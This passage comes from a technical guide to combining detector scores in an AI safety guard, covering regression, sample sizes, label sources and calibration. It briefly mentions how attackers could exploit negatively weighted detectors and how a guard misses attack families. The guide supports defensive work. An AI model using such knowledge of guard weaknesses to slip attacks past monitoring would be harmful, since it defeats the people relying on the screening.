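Here y is the label, p is the predicted probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which does not apply to the intercept. A harmful request with a predicted probability of 0.34 has a log-loss of 1.07. At 0.01 the log-loss would be 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

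To find the minimum, the software repeatedly moves each coefficient in the direction that lowers the loss. It gets the direction from the gradient, the slope of the loss for each coefficient:

slope for βᵢ = average of (p − y)xᵢ + 2λβᵢ

slope for b = average of (p − y)

Suppose the training data is just the two requests from the invented guard, with the teacher's request labelled harmless and the disguised attack labelled harmful. The current coefficients give them probabilities of 0.29 and 0.34. Without a penalty, the slope for the classifier is (0.29 × 0.60 − 0.66 × 0.95) / 2, or −0.23, so its coefficient should rise. The slope for the pattern matcher is 0.14, so its coefficient should fall. One step of size 1 would move the classifier from 5 to 5.23 and the pattern matcher from 2 to 1.86.

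The penalised loss has one minimum, so the starting values don't affect the answer if the software runs for long enough. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to the intercept b is zero, so the average predicted probability over the training data equals the share of harmful requests in it. If that share is higher than in live traffic, the intercept needs a correction, which a later section covers.

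Before testing, the team should read the coefficients and look at the requests behind any that have an unexpected sign or a very large value. The team should then use the test data only once, because changing the model in response to the result turns it into more validation data. Zhou and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged 0.498% of harmless search results in their validation data, just under their limit of 0.5%. On the test data, the same threshold flagged between 0.59% and 0.65%.

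### What a coefficient means

A detector's coefficient is the change in log-odds when its score rises by 1 and the other scores stay the same. The classifier's coefficient is 5, so raising its score from 0.60 to 0.80 adds 1 to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For the teacher's request, this would raise the probability from 0.29 to 0.52.

A detector's coefficient in a regression depends on the other detectors' scores because detectors overlap. According to SpamAssassin's documentation, each rule affects the proper score of every other rule. Adding a detector can therefore change all the existing coefficients, so the team should refit them together.

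For yes-or-no detectors that are conditionally independent, the coefficients follow directly from the error rates. Suppose a detector fires on a share d of harmful requests and a share f of harmless ones. The log-odds of harm start at the log-odds of the prevalence. Each detector then adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which the earlier check of hand-set weights used only for detectors that fired:

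if it fires: ln(d / f)

if it doesn't fire: ln((1 − d) / (1 − f))

The regression includes the second value in the intercept for every request. When the detector fires, its coefficient has to replace the second value with the first:

β = ln(d / f) − ln((1 − d) / (1 − f))

Applying this to the invented error rates from the previous section gives:

| Detector | Added if it fires | Added if it doesn't | Coefficient |
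|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | 3.40 | −0.35 | 3.75 |
| Classifier | 3.56 | −1.18 | 4.74 |
| Encoding detector | 4.61 | −0.10 | 4.71 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0.69 | −0.29 | 0.98 |

The classifier's failure to fire is fairly good evidence that a request is harmless, because it catches 70% of attacks, while the encoding detector's is weak evidence, because it catches only 10%. In the invented regression, the pattern matcher's coefficient is 2, not 3.75. Overlap could explain a gap like this, because a phrase match adds less evidence when the classifier has already reacted to the same phrase.

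### Dividing weight between overlapping detectors

If two detectors are exact copies, the labels determine only the sum of their coefficients. For the pair in the double-counting example, that sum is 4.33, and the penalty determines how it is split between them.

When two detectors are exact copies, an L2 penalty, which sums the squared coefficients, favours splitting the weight equally between them. Two coefficients of 2.17 have squares that add up to about 9, while a single coefficient of 4.33 has a square of about 19. An L1 penalty sums absolute values instead, so it is 4.33 however the fit divides the weight. When the detectors are close but not exact copies, L1 tends to keep the more useful one and set the other's coefficient to exactly zero.

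L1 can save money, because the guard can skip detectors with a coefficient of zero. But a guard that relies on one detector fails when that detector fails, whether through an attack that avoids it or a bad update from the supplier. With L2, the guard would lose only half of the 4.33 if one detector failed. This helps only if the two detectors can fail separately, so it makes little difference for exact copies.

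The team can choose λ by fitting the regression with several values and keeping the one that gives the lowest log-loss, excluding the penalty, on the validation data.

### Perfect separation

Without a penalty, the coefficients can grow indefinitely. Suppose a detector scores every harmful training example +1 and every harmless one −1. If the intercept is zero, the log-loss is ln(1 + exp(−β)), which is 0.31 when β is 1, 0.13 when β is 2, 0.018 when β is 4 and 0.0003 when β is 8. The loss keeps falling as β grows, so the software stops at some arbitrary large value. Adding a penalty of 0.01β² creates a minimum at about 2.8.

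One detector can have this problem even if the data as a whole doesn't separate. In SpamAssassin's *3.2.0 rescoring*, a public log of the developers' 2007 update to the points, a rule for forged headers matched 14.7% of spam and no legitimate mail. An unpenalised regression would push that rule's coefficient towards infinity, although the data shows only that false positives are very rare.

Perfect separation can also be a sign that the attacks and the harmless requests came from different collections, a problem in several of the tests described earlier.

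### Detectors trained on the same examples

A classifier usually does better on the examples it was trained on, so fitting the regression to those same examples will make the classifier's coefficient too large. Suppose the classifier flags 99% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless requests in its training data, but 70% and 2% on new requests. The formula above gives a coefficient of 9.19 for the training data and 4.74 for the new requests.

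Out-of-fold scores avoid this. The team divides the training examples into five parts, trains the classifier on four, and scores the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every example a score from a classifier that was not trained on it. The team fits the regression to these scores and then retrains the classifier on all five parts for use in the guard. Keeping each attack family within one part prevents the classifier from training on close variants of the attacks it scores.

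A team usually can't retrain a supplier's detector, so the best substitute is to fit the regression to requests collected after the supplier finished training. Hand-written rules need the same care, because a rule someone wrote after reading an attack will always catch that attack.

### Signs, limits and combinations

A regression may give a negative coefficient to a detector meant to find harm. That coefficient may fit the training data, but attackers could then lower their risk score by triggering the detector on purpose. For this reason, SpamAssassin forbids negative scores for rules that look for spam.

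Rules that look for legitimate mail need negative scores, but large negative scores are risky. In the 2003 SpamAssassin bug report *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores*, several of these rules had scores between −5 and −6.6. The report warned that such scores would tempt spammers, since a message needs only 5 points to count as spam.

SpamAssassin's developers also keep every score at or below 5, because they don't want a single rule to be enough to mark a message as spam. The maximum is lower for rules that fire on more legitimate mail. Rules that fire on less than 0.01% of mail get a score of zero because there is too little data to score them. Developers can set a score by hand when they want a rare rule to count anyway. For version 3.2.0, they set 70 scores by hand and left 590 to the software.

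A team should apply such limits during the fit. If it deletes a negative coefficient afterwards, the other coefficients keep values that were appropriate only with the deleted one in the model.

A regression can include the product of two scores as an extra input, which lets the weight of one signal depend on another. Zhou and colleagues use three scores for each web page: its relevance to the search (r), signs of search manipulation (a) and the likelihood that it contains planted instructions (i). They also add the products ar and ir. The weight on manipulation then becomes:

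weight on a = βₐ + βₐᵣr

A positive βₐᵣ makes manipulation count for more on a highly relevant page. With one standard search method, their guard cut the share of planted pages that reached the model from 94% to 16%. They didn't fit the same regression without the products, so it's unclear whether the products helped. The number of possible products grows quickly with the number of detectors, so a team that adds a product should have a particular combination in mind and check that it improves the result on validation data. If alarms must never lower the risk, the whole expression for the weight has to stay at or above zero, not just βₐ.

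### Pulling the fit towards hand-set weights

A team with few labels can combine them with its own judgement. The usual L2 penalty pulls each coefficient towards zero, but a small change makes it pull towards the hand-set weight instead:

penalty = λ[(β₁ − cw₁)² + (β₂ − cw₂)² + … + (βₙ − cwₙ)²]

The constant c converts points into log-odds. The team can estimate it by fitting a logistic regression with the hand-set sum as its only input, where c is the coefficient on that sum. When λ is zero, the result is an ordinary logistic regression. When λ is very large, the coefficients stay at their hand-set values and the fit changes only the intercept.

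Suppose c is 10 in the invented guard. The hand-set weights then correspond to coefficients of 3, 4, 1.5 and 1.5, while fitting to the labels alone would give 2, 5, 1.5 and 0.5. If all the coefficients move together from the hand-set values toward the fitted ones, they have to go 84% of the way before the disguised attack ranks above the teacher's request, so a few labels wouldn't be enough to reverse the team's original order.

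This penalty is especially useful for rare attacks. If a detector never fires in the training data, only the penalty determines its coefficient. The usual penalty sets it to zero, while this one leaves it at the hand-set value.

*BurnRiSc* (Sanko, Tian and Guizani, 2026) tried a similar penalty outside AI safety. It looks for signs of burnout among open-source developers, using 14 signals such as work outside normal hours. Only ten developers in the data had publicly disclosed burnout. The method chooses weights that widen the gap between the groups' median risk scores, rather than fitting a logistic regression.

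Sanko and colleagues compared four sets of target weights. Pulling the fitted weights towards equal weights gave a gap of 0.243, while pulling them towards the researchers' own judgement of each signal's importance gave 0.187. Equal weights without any fitting gave 0.121. This comparison favours fitting because the fitted weights were tested on the same data used to fit them. Sanko and colleagues also left out each disclosed case in turn and refitted the weights. Seven of the ten left-out cases scored above the 80th percentile of the comparison group, compared with two expected by chance. They don't report this test for unfitted equal weights, so it is unclear whether fitting helps with new cases.

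Because ten cases are too few for 14 weights, they added a middle group of 12 developers whose activity had collapsed. But as written, the formula adds the gap between the comparison and middle groups to the gap between the middle and burnout groups. The middle group's median cancels out, so the 12 extra developers don't affect the weights.

*Causal-Audit* (Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2026) also starts from hand-set weights, but doesn't shrink the fitted weights towards them. It estimates the risk that a statistical method will find false causes in time-series data. For one type of risk, the starting coefficients are 2.0 for a steady trend, 1.0 for sudden breaks and 0.5 for each of two standard tests. The paper refines the weights on 396 synthetic datasets and keeps 100 for validation.

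Ruiz and colleagues describe this as combining "expert-informed priors" with data. A prior is a probability distribution for a coefficient before the fit, and their priors for the weights are centred on zero. The hand-set weights are therefore only starting values, which shouldn't affect the result once the fit has converged. For the experts' choices to influence the result, each prior would need to be centred on the hand-set value. A normal prior with centre cwᵢ and standard deviation σ is equivalent to the penalty above with λ = 1/(2σ²), if the loss is summed over all examples, not averaged.

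### How SpamAssassin sets its points

People write SpamAssassin's rules, but software sets most of their point values using mail that volunteers have sorted. Early versions used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate sets of points, varies and combines them, and keeps those that make fewer or less serious errors. Sergeant's *Internet Level Spam Detection and SpamAssassin 2.50* shows a sample run from 2003 that flagged 0.40% of legitimate mail and missed 9.36% of spam.

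The genetic algorithm was slow. *10-Fold Cross Validation* (Mason, 2004) reported that ten runs on about 38,000 messages each took four days. *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool* (Stern, 2004) offered a replacement that took about 15 seconds of processor time instead of several hours. It was a perceptron, a simple neural network that computes a weighted sum. It passed the sum through the logistic function, so its formula was the same as logistic regression's. It minimised squared error by default, with log-loss as an option.

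Stern converted the perceptron's weights into points with this formula:

points = −threshold × weight / intercept

The intercept is normally negative, so a positive weight gives positive points. A message reaches the threshold exactly when the perceptron's output reaches 0.5. With a threshold of 5, the invented guard's classifier would get 4.17 points and its pattern matcher 1.67. The teacher's request would score 4.25 and the disguised attack 4.46, both below the threshold, just as both fall below a probability of 0.5 in the regression.

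SpamAssassin switched to the perceptron with version 3.0 but later dropped it. When the developers updated the points for version 3.2.0 in 2007, the perceptron gave many rules either zero or the maximum. Even the forged-header rule, which had matched no legitimate mail, got zero. The table compares the perceptron's results on test mail with the genetic algorithm's. For the first set of rules, the perceptron's results came after considerable tuning.

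| Rules in use | Method | Legitimate mail flagged | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-statistics filter, no network checks | Perceptron | 0.12% | 5.51% |
| Word-statistics filter, no network checks | Genetic algorithm | 0.08% | 3.29% |
| Word-statistics filter and network checks | Perceptron | 0.10% | 1.70% |
| Word-statistics filter and network checks | Genetic algorithm | 0.08% | 1.24% |

The genetic algorithm took eight hours for the first set of rules but needed no tuning. With network checks alone, the perceptron flagged slightly less legitimate mail than the genetic algorithm (0.26% against 0.30%) but missed more spam (4.10% against 3.51%). These figures come from different amounts of mail.

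The developers suspected a bug and went back to the genetic algorithm without finding the cause. Squared error may have contributed. Its gradient includes an extra factor of p(1 − p), so the perceptron learned very little from its worst mistakes. For example, a spam message with a predicted probability of 0.01 had about a hundredth of the effect on the weights it would have had under log-loss. Changing the starting scores from 0 to 1 also seemed to help, although the starting point shouldn't affect a penalised log-loss fit that reaches its minimum. The 2007 results are therefore weak evidence against logistic regression.

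Both methods depended on the mail they were trained on. SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes a collection of about a million messages, sorted by about seven people. In SpamAssassin's 2009 discussion *generate new scores for 3.3.0 release*, a contributor found three high-scoring rules that fired on 44% to 90% of legitimate Japanese mail. The collection had too little Japanese mail for those mistakes to lower the rules' scores.

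SpamAssassin probably still uses the genetic algorithm. A 2019 copy of *generate-new-scores*, the script that updates SpamAssassin's points, runs the algorithm on rules added since the last full update. The script uses several years of legitimate mail to avoid false positives, but only two or three months of spam. It stops if it has fewer than 150,000 messages of either kind, or 100,000 with a relaxed setting. Hardin reports in *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix* that a nightly run of the same script stopped in April 2026 because it had only 66,682 legitimate messages. Hardin doesn't name the algorithm.

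In one undated SpamAssassin run, the updated rules and points reduced missed spam from 48.68% to 19.34% but raised the share of legitimate mail flagged from 0.51% to 1.14%.

### Learning whole-number points

A team can also turn fitted weights into whole-number points. Dividing the invented regression's coefficients by 0.5 gives 4 points for the pattern matcher, 10 for the classifier, 3 for the encoding detector and 1 for topic sensitivity. The log-odds are then 0.5 × (total − 12). The teacher's request totals 10.2 points and the disguised attack 10.7, which give the same probabilities as before.

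Real coefficients rarely divide evenly into whole numbers, and rounding them can change the ranking. If a team divided by 2 to get smaller numbers, the coefficients would become 1, 2.5, 0.75 and 0.25. Rounding 0.25 to zero would remove topic sensitivity from the score, and rounding 2.5 to 2 or 3 would change the classifier's weight by 20%.

RiskSLIM, a method that Ustun and Rudin published in 2019, searches whole-number points directly, so no rounding is needed. It minimises the log-loss plus a penalty for each input with non-zero points, which favours short tables. The team can limit the points, for example to between 0 and 5. Given enough time, the search can prove that no other table within the limits has a lower total of log-loss and penalties, but it may take a very long time when there are many inputs.

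FasterRisk, from Liu, Zhong and colleagues in 2022, is faster but doesn't provide that proof. It first finds several good regressions with few inputs and decimal coefficients. It then tries different multipliers for each regression and rounds the coefficients one at a time, up or down, whichever increases the log-loss less. The team gets several tables of similar quality and can pick the one that makes the most sense to the people who will use it.

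Both methods are easiest to read with yes-or-no inputs, so a guard team would usually replace the classifier's score with a few conditions, such as "above 0.5" and "above 0.9". Each condition gets its own points in the table, so very high scores can also get extra weight.

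## How much labelled data the fit needs

Confirmed attacks usually limit the fit, because they are much rarer than harmless requests. Suppose a team has labelled 50 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests, and a yes-or-no classifier fires on 35 of the attacks and 200 of the harmless requests. A regression on this detector alone gives a coefficient of 4.74, with a standard error of:

√(1/35 + 1/15 + 1/200 + 1/9,800) = 0.32

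The two terms for attacks (35 hit and 15 missed) make up 95% of the sum under the square root. Labelling another 10,000 harmless requests would lower the standard error only to 0.31, while labelling another 50 attacks would lower it to 0.23. But if one request in a thousand is an attack, finding 50 more in random traffic would require labelling about 50,000 requests.

### Ten attacks per weight

The best-known rule of thumb is to have ten events per variable, where events are cases in the rarer class. Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues (1996) tested it in *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable*, using data on 673 heart patients, 252 of whom died within ten years. They fitted a logistic regression with seven risk factors, then used it to simulate new samples with between 2 and 25 deaths per factor.

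With ten or more deaths per factor, they found no major problems. With two deaths per factor, the average coefficients of two factors were 30% and 40% too high, and the software found no solution in about a quarter of the samples. Even with 25 deaths per factor, over a fifth of the estimates for two factors, one rare and the other with a weak effect, were wrong by more than 100% of the true value. In a guard, the encoding detector and topic sensitivity could have the same problems.

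This rule requires 40 attacks for four detectors and 520 for 52. ModSec-Learn had 20,000 training attacks for its 52 rules, far more than required, but the burnout study had only ten cases for 14 weights.

Teams can easily overestimate how much data they have by counting all examples instead of events. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, a clinical study from 2026, planned for ten patients per variable instead of ten events. It had 115 patients but only 18 events for six variables, or three per variable, so it presents the regression as exploratory. Teams can also undercount the weights. Missing-value flags and products of scores each add a weight, and any detector the team tried and dropped still counts.

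The evidence for requiring ten events per variable is weak. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, compared three earlier simulation studies and found that only Peduzzi's supported it. A second, *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable* (2007), found acceptable results with fewer than ten in a range of circumstances, and the third found substantial problems even with more than ten.

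Part of the disagreement came from how the studies handled perfect separation. Discarding separated samples, as researchers commonly do, removes the ones with the strongest associations and distorts the results. Van Smeden and colleagues ran 465 simulated scenarios and found that the error also depends on the size of the true coefficient and the total number of examples. More harmless examples therefore help a little even when the number of attacks stays the same.

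They also tested Firth's correction, a penalty that keeps coefficients finite when the data separates. In scenarios with 6 to 10 events per variable, ordinary fits exaggerated the tracked coefficient by 8.4% on average, and corrected fits by 0.4%. Many statistics packages include the correction, so a team with a few hundred examples can easily use it. However, the simulations did not measure prediction errors.

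### A formula for the minimum

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, replace the fixed ratio with a calculation based on how well the model should predict. Their main criterion limits overfitting:

n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the total number of labelled examples and p is the number of coefficients, not counting the intercept. S is the shrinkage factor, the number by which the fitted coefficients need multiplying to suit new cases. Setting it to 0.9 accepts coefficients that are too large by about a tenth. R² is the Cox-Snell R², a measure of how much the detectors improve on predicting the same probability for every request:

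R² = 1 − exp(−2 × reduction in average log-loss)

With S = 0.9 and R² = 0.1, four detectors need about 340 examples and 52 need about 4,415. The team has to estimate R² before the fit, and a low estimate is safer because it gives a larger sample size. The highest possible R² depends on how common attacks are in the data. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) gives a maximum of 0.75 when half the cases are events and 0.11 when 1% are.

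The table applies the formula to four detectors. The R² used is that of one classifier, which catches 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests. This is a cautious choice because adding the other three detectors can only raise R².

| | Half the examples are attacks | 1% of the examples are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Examples needed | 58 | 880 |
| Attacks among them | 29 | 9 |

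Nine attacks for four weights is just over two per weight, close to the ratio that caused serious problems in Peduzzi's simulations. The other criteria can raise the minimum sample size, and the largest minimum applies. One limits how much better the model fits its training data than new data. Another requires estimating the overall share of events to within 0.05, which takes 385 cases when the share is a half. The 2020 guide adds a limit on the average error of the predicted probabilities.

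Absolute margins like these are too loose when attacks are rare. If 1% of requests are attacks, 16 examples are enough to estimate that share to within 0.05, but the estimate is useless because the margin is five times the share. Estimating the share to within a fifth of its true value takes about 96 labelled attacks. Similarly, a model that predicted 1% for every request would have an average error below 0.05.

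The formula is also too optimistic for good detectors. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, compared it with simulations of regressions with ten inputs. They required an average shrinkage factor of at least 0.9 and allowed at most a fifth of fits to fall below 0.8. At an AUROC of 0.75 the formula was roughly right, but at 0.90 it fell well short:

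| Share of events | Formula's minimum | Needed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 652 | 1,095 |
| 10% | 366 | 693 |
| 20% | 255 | 482 |

Doubling the sample size from the formula would have been enough in all three cases, so doubling is a sensible margin for a guard with an AUROC near 0.90. Liang and colleagues didn't simulate penalised regressions, which might need less data. But a penalty can't fully replace data, because the team has to choose the penalty's strength using the same small sample. Riley and colleagues warn that when a model looks excellent by chance, the estimated penalty is usually too weak.

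### Estimating each weight separately

Naive Bayes needs less data than logistic regression because it estimates each detector's coefficient separately. It uses the previous section's formula for conditionally independent detectors, which requires only each detector's hit rates on attacks and on harmless requests. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, showed that under some conditions the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. For logistic regression, it can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. At these rates, going from 4 detectors to 52 would multiply the requirement by about 3 for naive Bayes and by 13 for logistic regression.

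The drawback of naive Bayes is that it double-counts evidence, giving two copies of one detector full weight each. With unlimited data, logistic regression therefore does at least as well. Ng and Jordan tested both methods on 15 datasets and found that naive Bayes generally did better with few examples, while logistic regression usually caught up with or overtook it as the training set grew. Xue and Titterington ran further experiments in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* and doubted that the pattern is reliable.

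The regression in the original comparison also had no penalty, so the gap may be smaller in practice. A team with few labels can combine the two methods by fitting the regression with a penalty that pulls its coefficients towards the naive Bayes coefficients instead of towards hand-set weights.

### Where the labels come from

All these minimums apply only if the examples are independent and represent the traffic the guard will screen. Labelled attacks rarely meet both conditions, because each way of collecting them favours some attacks over others.

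The easiest labels to get come from reviewing requests that the current guard flagged. If the team then assumes that every other request was harmless, the regression learns to miss the same kinds of attack as the current guard. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests are attacks, and the encoding detector fires on 100 attacks and 99 harmless requests. With correct labels, its coefficient would be 4.71. But the current guard gives that detector a low hand-set weight, so it flags only 600 attacks, including 20 of the 100 encoded ones. The 400 missed attacks, 80 of them encoded, are labelled harmless, and the coefficient falls to 2.95.

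Leaving unflagged requests out of the data avoids labelling missed attacks as benign. It doesn't bias the coefficients if the flags depend only on the scores in the regression and the regression's formula is right. But predictions at lower scores, where all the missed attacks are, have to be extrapolated from the flagged requests.

Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can supply attacks that rarely appear in traffic. Their prompts show what skilled attackers can do, but not how often each kind of attack occurs. If they save only the prompts that got past the guard, the data will make the guard's best detectors look useless, because the attacks those detectors stopped were left out. Recording every attempt avoids this problem.

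Synthetic attacks are easy to generate, but a language model tends to repeat its own phrasing, and the regression may give a high weight to whichever detector responds to that phrasing. Generating harmless requests with the same model reduces this problem, because the phrasing then appears in both classes. User reports are likely to miss successful attacks. People complain when a guard blocks them or an answer upsets them, but an attacker who got the answer they wanted has no reason to report it.

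Of these sources, only a random audit of unflagged traffic can show how many attacks the guard misses, but it requires a large sample. If the guard catches 90% of attacks and one request in a thousand is an attack, about one unflagged request in 10,000 is a missed attack. An audit of 3,000 unflagged requests then has a 74% chance of finding none. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, that at most about one unflagged request in 1,000 is an attack, which still allows for about 1,000 misses in a million requests.

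To find more attacks for the same effort, the team can review 10% of the requests that scored just below the threshold and 0.1% of the rest. Each reviewed request then gets a weight of 10 or 1,000 in the fit, to account for the requests that nobody reviewed. One wrong label with a weight of 1,000 can distort the result, so a second person should check any attack found among the low scores. Reviewers shouldn't see the guard's scores, because they may label requests to match.

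### Many variants, few examples

A thousand rewordings of one jailbreak contain much less information than a thousand different attacks. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent examples like this:

independent examples = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attacks and m is the number of variants in each family. The correlation ρ measures how similarly the detectors score variants of the same attack, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical scores. Suppose a team generates 100 variants of each of 20 attacks. The 2,000 prompts are equivalent to about 40 independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and to 20 if ρ is 1. Under the rule of ten, 40 independent prompts are enough for four detectors but far too few for 52.

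The same problem affects other grouped data, such as the network layouts in the study of AI agents, where the regression did not outperform equal weights. Giving each variant a weight of 1/m stops the largest families from dominating the fit, but only new families add much information.

### When labels are scarce

A team can estimate how accurate its detectors are without labels, from how often they agree. Suppose three yes-or-no detectors make independent errors, do better than chance, and are equally accurate on attacks and harmless requests. Let a be twice a detector's accuracy minus 1. Then for each pair, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their a's. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of requests, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the detector that belongs to the first two pairs:

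a = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

This detector is therefore right 90% of the time. The calculation fails when the detectors' errors overlap. Two copies of one detector always agree, so the calculation would put both at 100% accuracy. Rare attacks are also a problem, because detectors agree on most traffic by not firing.

*Snorkel* (2017) uses agreement in a similar way to create training labels, which is called weak supervision. Users write labelling functions, which are rules that guess a label, and the software handles their errors and conflicts. In its evaluations, the results came close to those from large hand-labelled training sets. For a guard, the labelling functions should use information that the detectors lack, such as whether the account was later banned. If they only repeat the detectors' outputs, the regression can't learn about attacks that all the detectors miss.

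*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) applies weak supervision to a problem closer to combining detectors. Its method, Weaver, combines the scores of several imperfect verifiers (models that judge whether an answer is correct) and uses the total to pick the best of many answers. The paper reports that weighted combinations beat equal weights because the verifiers differ in accuracy.

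The gain isn't always large. For 8-billion-parameter models on one set of exam questions, the paper's fitted curves predict that, with 100 candidate answers, accuracy is 68.6% for Weaver and 67.9% for the unweighted combination.

A small set of examples can be enough when there are only a few weights to fit. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI fitted weights for safety features, although it used them to train a model and not to screen requests. The features are statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology, judgemental language or disallowed content. The researchers fitted a safety reward to rankings of answers based on the content policy. For a request the model should refuse, a short apology ranks above a judgemental refusal, and disallowed content ranks last. They combined this reward with a separate one for helpfulness, and published synthetic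 examples for fitting the weights.

A guard team could use this idea by writing pairs of requests that its policy ranks, such as the disguised attack ranked above the teacher's quotation. A logistic regression on the differences in detector scores within each pair would then estimate the weights. The intercept cancels out of each difference, so the team would still need ordinary labels to estimate it and get a probability.

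### Testing whether there is enough data

A team can use a learning curve to check whether its own labels are good enough, which sample-size rules can't show. The team sets aside several attack families and some recent harmless requests for testing. It then fits the regression to 5 of the remaining families, then 10, 20 and 40, including harmless training requests in each fit. The subsets should grow by whole families, because adding variants of the same attacks makes the data look larger than it is.

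At each size, the team repeats the fit with about 20 random selections of families. It sets the thresholds so that every fit and the hand-set sum flag the same share of harmless validation requests. Setting a threshold for a very low share takes many more harmless requests, as a later section explains. The figures below are invented and show detection rates on unseen families at a false-positive rate of 1%.

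| Attack families in training | Regression, median fit | Regression, worst of 20 fits | Hand-set sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 38% | 66% |
| 10 | 68% | 55% | 66% |
| 20 | 73% | 67% | 66% |
| 40 | 74% | 71% | 66% |

With 10 families, the typical fit beats the hand-set sum, but an unlucky selection of families would make the guard much worse. With 20, even the worst fit is slightly better than the hand-set sum, so the team has a reason to switch. Doubling to 40 families adds only one point to the median, which suggests that a new detector would help more than further labels. If the curve were still rising steeply, adding attack families would be the better choice. A curve that levels off below the hand-set sum suggests that the training attacks don't resemble the test attacks, or that their labels are wrong.

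Riley and colleagues advise against splitting the data and prefer to fit the model to all of it, then check the model on random resamples. This uses a small sample well, but ordinary resamples contain the same attack families as the training data, so they can't show how the guard handles a new family. A compromise is to repeat the test with different families held out each time, then fit the final regression to all the data. The repeated tests also show how much the result depends on the choice of test families. With only five test families, one unusual family can move the average detection rate by up to 20 percentage points.

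## Turning the combined score into a probability

A guard's output works as a probability only if the guard is calibrated. For example, about 30% of the requests it gives a 30% chance of being harmful should turn out to be harmful. A learning curve doesn't show this, because it shows how many attacks the guard catches, which depends only on how the guard ranks requests.

### Why a score of 0.7 is not a 70% risk

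A hand-set sum of 0.7 can't be read as a 70% chance that a request is an attack, because the weights don't reflect how common attacks are. Suppose 20% of attacks and 0.2% of harmless requests score about 0.7. If half of all requests are attacks, 99% of the requests with that score are attacks. If one request in a thousand is an attack, only 9% are.

A logistic regression learns this from the labels, so its predictions are right on average for its training data. Without a penalty, they are also right on average for the training requests on which a given yes-or-no detector fires. If the pattern matcher fires on 200 training requests and 60 of them are harmful, the predictions for those 200 average exactly 30%. But predictions for smaller groups can be wrong even in the training data. For example, two detectors firing together might be weaker evidence than the sum of their coefficients implies.

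Calibration usually gets worse after deployment. Overfitted coefficients are too large, which pushes the probabilities for new requests too close to 0 or 1. Attackers also change their methods, suppliers update detectors, and attacks are usually much rarer in live traffic than in training data.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows where the probabilities are wrong. The team sorts labelled requests into bins by predicted probability, then plots the share of harmful requests in each bin against the bin's average prediction. A calibrated guard's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean the predictions are too high. The figures below are invented.

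| Predicted probability | Requests | Average prediction | Harmful share | Gap | Share of requests × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 800 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| 0.8–1 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.012 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum of the last column, here 0.055. It is small because 80% of the requests are in the lowest bin, where the gap is only 0.02. The gap is much larger for the riskiest requests, which the guard gives a 95% chance of being harmful when only 65% are. In real traffic the lowest bin would hold an even larger share of requests, so the team should also check the top bins separately.

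The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. If every request is assigned its bin's average prediction, the Brier score here is 0.072. Replacing each prediction with the fraction of requests in its bin that are harmful would lower the score to 0.063.

The Brier score also measures how well a guard separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which ECE doesn't. In this example, 9.3% of requests are harmful, so a guard that gave every request a probability of 9.3% would have an ECE of zero despite being useless. Its Brier score would be 0.084, which is worse than the score of the guard in the table. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that judge answers, relies mainly on the Brier score and log-loss for this reason. It also warns that ECE can be substantially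 biased and depends on the choice of bins.

Many studies of guard models calculate ECE from the model's confidence in its own verdict. A 3% probability of harm then counts as 97% confidence that the request is harmless, and the study compares that confidence with how often such verdicts are correct.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling converts a score s into a probability with a logistic regression that has s as its only input:

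p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b)))

The slope a sets how quickly the risk rises with the score, and the intercept b sets the overall level.

Isotonic regression finds the step function that best fits the labels without ever falling as the score rises. Suppose four equal-sized groups of requests, ordered from lowest to highest score, are 2%, 10%, 6% and 40% harmful. The second and third are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both 8%. Because it doesn't assume a particular curve, it needs more data than Platt scaling. Merging also creates ties, so the guard can no longer rank the requests within a step.

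If the team fitted the weights to labeled examples, it should calibrate on different ones, because predictions for the training examples are usually too confident.

### Calibrating a hand-set sum

A team can calibrate a hand-set sum too, by applying Platt scaling to it. The weights stay as people chose them, and only the slope and intercept come from labels. Suppose the fit gives the invented guard a slope of 10 and an intercept of −8:

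| | Hand-set sum | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 2 (disguised attack) | 0.44 | −3.6 | 2.7% |
| Stopping threshold | 0.50 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Request 1 (teacher) | 0.57 | −2.3 | 9.1% |
| A score of 0.7 | 0.70 | −1.0 | 27% |

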